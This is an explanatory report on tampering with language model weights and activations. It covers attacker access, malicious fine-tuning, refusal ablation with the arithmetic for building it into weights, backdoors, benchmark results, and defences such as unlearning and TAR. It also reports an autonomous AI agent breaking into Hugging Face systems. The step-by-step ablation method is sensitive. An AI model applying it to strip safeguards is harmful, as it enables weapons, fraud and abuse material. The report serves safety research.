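# Who can tamper with the internals of AI models, and when white-box robustness matters

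## What is tampering with model internals, and who can do it?

Tampering with the internals of an AI model means changing the numbers inside it so that it behaves differently from the version its developer approved. This report mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Most people who want to get past a refusal try rewording the request. Tampering is another way to get past it, but it requires access that ordinary users lack. Those who have this access are people who download a model, customers who pay to customise one, employees of the developer, thieves, and companies that run models for others.

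### What is inside a model

A language model converts input text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how this calculation goes, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user. They are stored in files that people can copy, publish or steal.

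*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. They differ from input to input and are used only during that processing.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new data, and anyone with suitable access can do it. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft better contracts. *Malicious fine-tuning* uses the same procedure to remove safeguards or add harmful capability, for example by training the model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests. Developers sometimes do this to their own models as a worst-case test.

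A *safeguard* is any measure against harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that scan inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run the model themselves can trivially disable the surrounding safeguards, leaving only those in the weights.

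An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, such as DeepSeek's R1. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes more levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models that are fully open. Some models are available only through an application such as a chatbot. Customers can reach others from their own software through an API (a programming interface), and some APIs also let them fine-tune the model. Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open are those whose developers also publish the training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most developers of such models publish the weights without the data or the training code. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but cannot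 recall copies of an open one.

### Three places to attack

Write *W* for all the weights together, *x* for the input and *y* for the output. Pick any layer in the middle of the model and write *h* for the activations there. The calculation then falls into two stages, one that leads up to *h* and one that leads on from it:

*h* = *g*(*x*, *W*), then *y* = *k*(*h*, *W*).

An attacker can interfere at three points.

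- **The input.** The attacker replaces *x* with some other text *x*′ and leaves the rest alone, so that *y* = *k*(*g*(*x*′, *W*), *W*). A prompt that gets round a safeguard in this way is a *jailbreak*.
- **The activations.** The attacker adds a change *d* while the model is running, so that *y* = *k*(*h* + *d*, *W*). Activation steering works like this.
- **The weights.** The attacker adds a change *D* to the weights, so that *y* = *k*(*g*(*x*, *W* + *D*), *W* + *D*). Fine-tuning is the usual way of finding a useful *D*.

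*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classes the second and third as tampering, but not the first. This grouping makes sense because a prompt can change the activations only to values that some text can produce, while an attacker using *d* can push *h* to values that no text would produce.

The three also differ in how long they last. A jailbreak affects only the conversation that contains it, so the user has to send it again in the next one. A change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it, so only people who control the running software can do it. A change to the weights stays in the file and is included in every copy.

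An attacker can often reproduce a change to the activations by changing the weights instead. Suppose a layer computes *h* = *Az* + *b*, where *z* comes from the layer below and *A* and *b* are part of the weights *W*. Adding the same *d* to *h* on every run gives *Az* + (*b* + *d*), which is the same as replacing *b* with *b* + *d* in the weights. An attacker who has found a useful *d* can therefore often build it into the model file and share it. Refusal ablation, which removes the internal direction that represents refusing a request, can likewise be applied to either the activations or the weights.

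*D* can also arise without training or malice. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, so *D* consists of many small rounding errors. Companies quantise models every day to cut costs.

*White-box access* is the usual term for both reading a model's internals and changing them, but these are different abilities. (*Black-box access* allows only inputs and outputs.) Someone who can read the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the output, and use those calculations to search for jailbreaks instead of relying on trial and error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed models. In both cases, the attacker still controls only the input *x* to the target model. Conversely, a customer who fine-tunes a closed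 model through an API changes its weights without seeing them.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that older research on attacks mostly assumed that even the strongest attackers could see a model's weights but not alter its behavior. Letting attackers alter an image classifier would have made the problem trivial, since they could simply train it to give wrong answers. The problem is not trivial for language models, because attackers often want to use the altered model. Rando and colleagues also warn against taking the phrase "un-finetunable model" literally, since anyone who has the weights can in principle edit them. The relevant test is whether the edits achieve anything useful.

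*White-box robustness* is how well a model's safe behaviour survives an attacker with white-box access. *Tamper resistance* is a narrower term for the amount of effort needed to undo a safeguard by tampering. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make harmful changes burdensome.

### Who has the access

Five kinds of actor matter in practice. The table lists them roughly from least to most access, with the prompt-only user for comparison.

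| Actor | Can change | Cost | Who could notice | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only user | The input *x* | Time, perhaps a subscription | Whoever runs the model | None |
| Fine-tuning customer | *W*, by way of uploaded data | Training fees, often small | The developer | Weaker refusals on every later prompt |
| Inference provider | *W*, *h* and the surrounding software | Little; some changes save money | Customers, mostly from outputs | Control over what others receive |
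| Insider | *W*, training data or code | Little money; risk of prosecution | Colleagues, through logs and saved versions | A change that reaches all users |
| Holder of a full copy | *W*, *h* and every safeguard on that copy | Computing and skill; for a thief, also the break-in | After a download, usually nobody | Lasting removal of safeguards, no oversight |

The last column matters because an attacker who can already get what they want by prompting the model has no reason to tamper. Regulators and developers make a similar comparison for whole releases when they discuss *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

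A fine-tuning customer sends examples to the developer, which computes *D* and keeps the result on its own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding that ten hostile examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, though both the model and the price are now old. The customer's main disadvantage is that the developer can inspect the examples, monitor the altered model's outputs and shut it down.

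An *inference provider* runs a model on its own machines and sells access to the outputs. If the model is open, the provider has also downloaded a full copy and so fits the last row of the table too, but unlike others in that row, it has customers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the provider as controlling everything between the request and the reply, while the client receives only text and a little accompanying data. The most likely motive for tampering is to save money. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a range of conduct, from honest companies whose software differs in detail, to companies that quantise the model without telling anyone, to companies that serve a different model under the requested name. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also raises a safety concern, that a provider might prefer a version with its refusals removed because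 refusals annoy customers.

*Insiders* are people with legitimate access to the developer's systems. An insider could plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, in the official version of the model, and every customer would then receive it with the next update. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) observes that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business, while the more junior engineers who train the models work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention. Either could face criminal prosecution, a threat that hardly deters someone who downloads a model anonymously.

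A *holder of a full copy* can tamper most freely. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, though that model too is now several generations old. The largest current models are harder to run and fine-tune. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge that the computing power and expertise required concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. They divide actors by resources into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations comparable to the original developer.

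The small size of the upper tiers offers little protection. As Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Whoever tampers first therefore does nearly all the work. Running a very large model still takes expensive hardware, so some barrier remains.

Someone who steals a closed model can tamper with it in much the same ways as someone who downloads an open one. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them worth stealing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

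The table has no row for attackers who need no access to the model. Developers gather training text from public websites, and someone who plants the right documents there may influence *W* before the model exists. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) puts these attackers in the same class as people who pass on tampered copies of a finished model, much as security engineers group attacks on a software supply chain.

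### Misuse and sabotage

A thief and an insider may hold identical model files, but they threaten different people. The thief can alter the stolen copy however they like, but not the official version that the developer's customers use. An insider who alters the official version harms those customers. Most practical questions about tampering depend on whether the attacker can change the official version or only a copy.

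In *misuse*, the person who tampers with the model either uses it themselves or passes it to others who want it altered. The users know about the change, and any victims are third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack. In *sabotage*, someone alters a model that other people rely on, and those people do not know it has been altered.

This field has no settled vocabulary. Che and colleagues use "tampering" for any change to weights or activations, whoever makes it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word only for secret interference with a system's development, which roughly limits it to sabotage. A presentation by Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, lists misuse as a distinct attacker goal and separately lists the powers an attacker may have, including sending queries and controlling the model. Banerjee and Aarne call it "model sabotage" when an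 attacker makes a model less capable and "model subversion" when an attacker plants malicious behaviour. This report counts both as sabotage because in both cases the user gets something other than what they were promised.

The two problems call for different remedies. Making safeguards harder to remove may help against misuse, because fewer people will manage it if it takes months of expert work instead of an afternoon. Checking whether the model has been altered doesn't help, because the misuser wants an altered model.

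Tamper resistance does little against sabotage. A provider can leave the resistant model *W* untouched and run another in its place, and an insider can swap the files. *W*'s properties don't protect customers whose requests go to another model, so customers need evidence that the model is unaltered. The standard tool is a *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that comes out different if even one weight has changed. The developer publishes the hash with a digital signature, and anyone who holds the file can recalculate the hash and compare.

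A 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that theft of models and tampering with them are separate concerns. The company hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its production systems. Theft of the public models was not a concern, because anyone could already download them, but their users needed to know whether the intruder had changed any. The company reported no evidence that it had.

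Some cases are harder to classify as misuse or sabotage. Someone who uploads a model with its refusals removed is enabling misuse if they label it accurately, but committing sabotage if they upload it under a trusted developer's name, even though *D* is the same in both cases. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a company that then offers the model to the public misleads its users unintentionally. Checking a hash would not catch this problem because the company made the change itself, so it would need to test the model again.

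How well users can check a model for tampering depends on their access to it. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can check hashes and signatures, while users of a closed model can only study its behaviour from outside, for example by comparing its answers with earlier ones or repeating published benchmarks. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer signed, so it does not reveal a backdoor that an insider planted before the signing. For that reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to sign and check the weights at each stage of development, so that they detect a swapped file before it becomes the official version.

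## What can people who download open weights do to a model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters, retrain it, edit its weights and alter its activations while it runs. The developer has no control over these changes and usually doesn't find out about them. Most of the cheap methods stop a model from refusing to use knowledge it already has, while teaching it something new is harder.

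### Discarding filters and retraining

The easiest step is to run the model without the filters its developer uses on its own service. Downloaders don't have to use these filters, even if the developer publishes them with the weights. Downloaders can also delete the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that developers tend to place before every conversation.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Agarwal ran the tests on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and on another company's machines, which ran the same official weights with no filter.

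For some purposes an attacker may not need to tamper with a model at all, because it already doesn't refuse. British and American government institutes jointly evaluated K3's hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to the news site Forkast, the model helped to develop attacks on software and to carry out offensive operations "without pushback".

If the model does refuse, the oldest way to remove its refusals is to fine-tune it on examples of compliance. The attacker can adjust every weight or use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer numbers. Suppose one block of weights has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. The attacker keeps the block fixed during training, trains one column of 1,000 numbers and one row of 1,000, and adds their product to the block. This changes all million weights after training only 2,000 numbers. In practice, people use several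 such columns and rows, but they still train far fewer numbers than the block contains.

People who download a model can weaken its refusals by fine-tuning it on very little data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion weights on just ten harmful examples each. The smallest model then refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests, and attacks on it succeeded more than 70% of the time. The larger models did about as badly. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports a similar result with harmless data. Downloaders have little reason to care whether the data is harmless, since nobody inspects it, but this matters a good deal to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service.

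These are small models, but most refusals can also be removed from a larger one at low cost. The best evidence comes from an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* dates the evaluation to April 2026 and describes K2.5 as the strongest open-weight language model of the time. According to a newsletter item, *Kimi K2.5*, one tester spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing, and cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core capabilities. The 100% presumably refers to a chosen set of requests, because the same evaluation found that K2.5 refused fewer questions about weapons than comparable closed models.

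### Ablating refusals and steering activations

Refusal ablation requires no training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused.

A "direction" here has its ordinary geometric meaning. The activations at one point in a model form a list of numbers, *h*, and a list of numbers can be read as an arrow in space. Let *r* be an arrow of length one that points the way activations tend to shift when the model is about to refuse. Researchers find *r* by comparing average activations on harmful requests with average activations on harmless ones. The product *h*·*r* (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) then measures how far *h* points towards refusal. Ablation subtracts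 exactly that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*.

If *h* and *r* had only two numbers each, say *h* = (3, 4) and *r* = (0, 1), then *h*·*r* = 3×0 + 4×1 = 4, and *h*′ = (3, 4) − 4×(0, 1) = (3, 0). This removes the refusal part and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. In a real model, *h* has thousands of numbers and *r* is spread across all of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

An attacker can apply this formula every time the model runs, or build it into the weights once. If *A* is a block of weights whose output feeds into *h*, replacing *A* with *A* − *rr*ᵀ*A* removes the *r* part from any output of the block. In the two-number example, this sets the bottom row of *A* to zero, so the block no longer contributes to the second entry of *h*. Once every block that feeds into *h* has been changed this way, the altered file behaves exactly like the original with ablation switched on. Anyone can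 run it without knowing how ablation works. Hobbyists call the result an "abliterated" model.

Arditi and colleagues measured the effect on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. The unaltered Qwen model with 72 billion weights complied with 8.5% of them, and the edited version with 78%. The edited version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights complied with 62.9% when the researchers left out Meta's system prompt, as a downloader would, and 4.4% when they included it.

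The edit did little other damage. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. The only consistent loss, usually one to three points, was on a test of truthfulness. Many of that test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of altering a 70-billion-weight model at under $5. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model of the same size had cost others nearly $200.

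*Activation steering* adds a fixed amount of a chosen direction instead of removing whatever is there:

*h*′ = *h* + *αr*,

where *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues used this to make a model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A negative *α* pushes the other way, but less neatly than ablation does. With *α* = −4, steering also turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). For another input, with *h* = (5, 1), it overshoots to (5, −3), while ablation gives (5, 0). Steering is the more general method, though, because *r* can stand for something other than refusal, such as a tone or a political slant. Researchers routinely use both formulas as laboratory instruments. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, applied them to newer Llama and Qwen models to check that it had found the right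 direction.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found many of them far apart. When they removed the safety direction, refusals of hateful or criminal requests fell sharply, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or that assumed the model had a body. This gives a defender little protection, because those are not the refusals an attacker wants to remove. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds still suppressed most of them. *Minionese* (2026) reviews a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Under some jailbreaks, the activations still mark a request as harmful while the model answers it. Ablation may likewise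 leave the representation of harmfulness intact and only break its link to refusal.

It is less clear how well these cheap edits work on the largest current models. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to larger models. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes attempts to steer Kimi K2.5. Steering was very effective at removing the model's bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, but reduced its refusals much less. Fine-tuning did remove the refusals, for under $500, so the limits of steering affect which method an attacker chooses more than whether the attack succeeds.

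### Removing a refusal and adding a capability

Refusal ablation uses no examples of harmful answers, so if an ablated model gives correct instructions for something dangerous, it must have learned them in its original training. Fine-tuning on ten examples is similar, because ten examples can teach a model to comply but can teach it hardly any chemistry. In both cases, the model's existing knowledge limits how dangerous the tampered model can be.

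Casper and colleagues treat adding harmful capabilities as a separate aim, and it is much more demanding than removing refusals, which takes very little data, computing power or expertise. They explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first phase of training, from trillions of word fragments. Someone who wants to add a body of knowledge afterwards has to find data that contains it, and for the most dangerous subjects such data is scarce or secret. They also need enough computing power to train on it at length, and people who can tell whether the model's new answers are right, since a model that has learned to sound like a weapons expert may still be wrong.

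This distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a model may hold relevant knowledge but use it badly, and fine-tuning on good examples can help it use that knowledge better. The distinction is still useful for judging how much risk different users pose. An amateur with a model stripped of its safeguards gets roughly the answers the same model would have given if it had been willing to cooperate. An expert group with its own data might get more capability from the model than the developer saw in testing.

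### What TamperBench found

Papers on tampering use different models, attacks and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Other researchers had trained five of these, all versions of one Llama 3 model, to resist tampering.

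They scored safety with StrongREJECT, in which an AI grader rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They scored capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects. For almost every pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations of the attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

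Of the nine attacks, the table lists the six that trained the model on harmful data, with each attack's average harmfulness score across models. In *jailbreak-tuning*, the attacker trains the model to comply with one kind of jailbreak prompt.

| Attack | What the attacker trains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Compliance when the prompt sets another of the model's aims against refusing | 0.84 |
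| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small add-on, on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Compliance when a trigger appears in the prompt | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Compliance, using harmful examples in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Compliance when the prompt asks for a certain style | 0.76 |

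Two of the other three attacks imitated a user who means no harm, through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. One updated all the weights and the other used LoRA, and both raised the harmfulness scores somewhat. The third attack changed the activations while the model was running, and had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The nine attacks did not include refusal ablation.

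Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models, though its lead over plain fine-tuning was small. More importantly, every model had at least one attack that pushed its score above 0.74 within the 10% limit. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The five defended versions did little better, apart from one that had lost much of its ability before the attacks.

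The 10% limit partly determines how much capability survives in these results. Hossain and colleagues selected only versions that kept at least 90% of the original score. Their results show that an attacker who searches can always find such a version, though a careless attacker may not. When the researchers dropped the limit and selected only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, which would leave it compliant but of little use.

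Small models can score lower after malicious attacks without resisting them better. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for its relative with 8 billion, but the two refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing, as one would expect if tampering exposes ability without adding any.

In the few tests Hossain and colleagues ran on larger models, size alone gave no protection. LoRA fine-tuning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion to 0.93, both higher than the scores for the 8-billion-weight versions.

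TamperBench is good evidence that anyone can remove refusals from these models, but weak evidence about how much real harm the altered models could do. StrongREJECT does not test whether instructions work, so a convincing but wrong answer can score well, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. A smaller problem is that scores vary with the grader. A second, more lenient automatic grader gave the standard 8-billion-weight Llama model an average of 0.76, compared with the main grader's 0.85, though the overall pattern held.

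### Altered models in circulation

People outside laboratories alter models in large numbers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, mostly to run them on ordinary computers.

Until late 2025, removing a language model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works inside. Then a free program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 altered originals a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

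The copies make altered models hard to withdraw, even though three accounts made 52% of them and a host might be able to act against those three. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but other copies remain elsewhere. Businesses take part as well. A company that sells access to AI models commissioned an altered version with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and volunteers made 73 more copies of it.

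These counts are uncertain because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify what it found and did not check a sample by hand. It also counted uploads, which may include the same weights many times. Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests either. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1% on average.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, of which 25 had more than a million downloads each and one had over 19 million. That last model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safety training. Nobody had tampered with it, and many of its users presumably wanted a starting point for ordinary work. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, adds that automated systems inflate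 download counts by fetching the same files repeatedly, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people counts as only one download. The survey still finds that downloads track other measures of use fairly well, so they give a rough idea of a model's popularity, though they are a poor measure of misuse.

The applications people build on altered models are better evidence of their purposes. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended an altered model. It classed a quarter of them (411) as explicitly malicious, meant for hacking, fraud, malware or similar ends. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and chatbots were the most common type. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth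 began before the one-command program appeared and coincided with easier ways to install models, so ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of altered models available.

There is also direct evidence of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums about uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial chatbots for criminals. The researchers also identified 52 applications on public websites that ran on uncensored models, and some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

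Few of these operators seem to have trained new abilities into a model. 10a Labs found that the hacking tools in its collection were conventional software wrapped around altered models that others had made, and that the malicious part came from prompts and design. There is also far more evidence of availability and intent than of damage. A malware generator on GitHub may have no users or produce malware that does not work.

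The case for real harm is strongest for image models. Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing research that includes work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. A person with one of these altered models needs no further skill or equipment to commit the crime, because the images themselves are the harm, whereas acting on a text model's advice about weapons does take further skill or equipment.

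### Who can run and alter the largest models?

Most of this activity involves small models. Of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs counted, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The largest open models are a greater concern because they come closest to the best closed models in capability. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind.

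Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called the world's largest open-weight model on its release, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each word fragment, but the machine has to hold all of them ready. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the files at 1.56 terabytes, even after Moonshot compressed them. Holding them would take at least 25 well-equipped Mac minis, which would run the model too slowly to be useful. When DeepSeek's R1 came out, many people believed they were running it at home, but most had one of the much smaller versions released with it. K3 came with no such versions.

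Estimates of the cost of hardware to run Kimi K3 vary widely. Moonshot advises using 64 or more specialised chips to serve many customers quickly. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, prices that setup at about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million), with a power draw of 45 kilowatts. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum cost at 2 million yuan (nearly $300,000). One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

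An attacker could also rent these chips. If each costs $3 an hour, 16 of them cost $48 an hour, or a little over $1,000 a day. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, even with LoRA, so an attacker would need more than 16 chips, and some attempts would probably fail. Stripping K3's refusals would therefore plausibly cost thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands, but very probably not millions. This estimate extrapolates from the Kimi K2.5 result and could be too high or too low, but it suggests that hardware limits who can keep such a model running much more than it limits who can alter it.

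*Hobbyists* can alter small and medium-sized models at home for almost nothing, and many of the thousand or so accounts that 10a Labs found producing altered models probably belong to them. A skilled and determined hobbyist could rent machines long enough to alter K3 and publish the result. Few could afford to keep it running, which would cost about $35,000 a month on the same assumptions. Most will use smaller models or pay a company that hosts a large one. According to 张, six inference platforms outside China supported K3 on the day of its release, but a host can decline to serve an altered version.

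*Organised groups*, such as criminal businesses, can afford both steps. At $19.99 a month, about 1,800 subscribers would cover the rent for the chips. Tse and colleagues judge that cost concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, which fits this group best if a modestly successful website counts as well-resourced. But these groups may not bother. The criminal services that Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs documented mostly use much smaller models, which suggests that the extra quality is not yet worth the price for erotic chat and simple malware.

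*States* can easily afford the hardware and remove refusals. Unlike other actors, they can also assemble the specialists and secret data needed to add a capability. States with strong AI developers gain least from a foreign open model, since they could train or commandeer one at home. A state with weapons scientists but no leading AI company gains more, because downloading a model saves it the enormous cost of training one from scratch.

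## Can safeguards inside open weights withstand tampering?

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove from an open-weight model, so researchers have looked for more durable safeguards. They have tried erasing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, training a model against simulated attacks, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can withhold. Filtering the training data has the best record so far, though it works much better for some dangers than for others. Most defences added to a finished model only delay an attacker, and many fail against attacks that involve no training.

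Many of these studies measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but is not itself hazardous. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

### Erasing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts, then fine-tunes the model to do badly on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability on the forget set. Another, *circuit breaking*, changes the model's activations. If a dangerous text originally produced activations *h*, the model is trained to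 produce activations *h*′ at right angles to them, so that *h*·*h*′ = 0. Later layers then no longer receive the information they used.

Unlearning can work well on a model nobody has tampered with, but fine-tuning can undo most of its effect. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested several methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. One of them, RMU, scrambles the activations that dangerous text produces. It cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2% and barely affected unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, usually for 500 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. The average biology score rose to 64.9%.

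Such a quick recovery suggests that the knowledge never left the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge soon came back, although the new text could hardly have taught it. This happened even though Che and colleagues had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared.

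### Training against simulated attacks

If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undo a safeguard, a developer can try to prepare the model for those steps. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which built on a technique that Henderson and colleagues had devised for an older type of language model. TAR works as follows:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
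2. Make a copy and attack it, by fine-tuning it on dangerous text for 64 steps.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy does on dangerous text, and calculate which changes to its weights would make it do worse.
4. Apply those changes to the original model, along with others that preserve its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat, 750 times in the main experiments, with attacks that use different data.

This amounts to solving one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker *a* starts from the weights *W* and finds a change *D*ₐ that makes the model better at the dangerous subject. In the outer problem, the defender chooses *W* to minimise

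*λ*₁ × (average over attackers *a* of *T*(*W* + *D*ₐ)) + *λ*₂ × *R*(*W*).

*T* is large when the attacked model does well on dangerous material, and *R* is large when the released model does badly on ordinary material. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims, and the researchers used 4 and 1 for biology. *D*ₐ depends on *W*, so an exact calculation would have to track how each small change to *W* affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating *D*ₐ as fixed when it updates *W*.

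The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results by training the attacked model towards uniform predictions, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker for all 64 steps. The more obvious choice is to reverse the attacker's aim by making the attacked model's predictions as wrong as possible, but this only taught the model to disrupt the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded.

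The table gives their results for biology.

| Version of Llama 3 | Unrelated subjects, before attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept the biology score fairly close to guessing, even though most of the attacks ran several times longer than the simulated ones. It also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by 12.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose users can choose another model. Some attacks that used LoRA or unusual training settings were more successful than average. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

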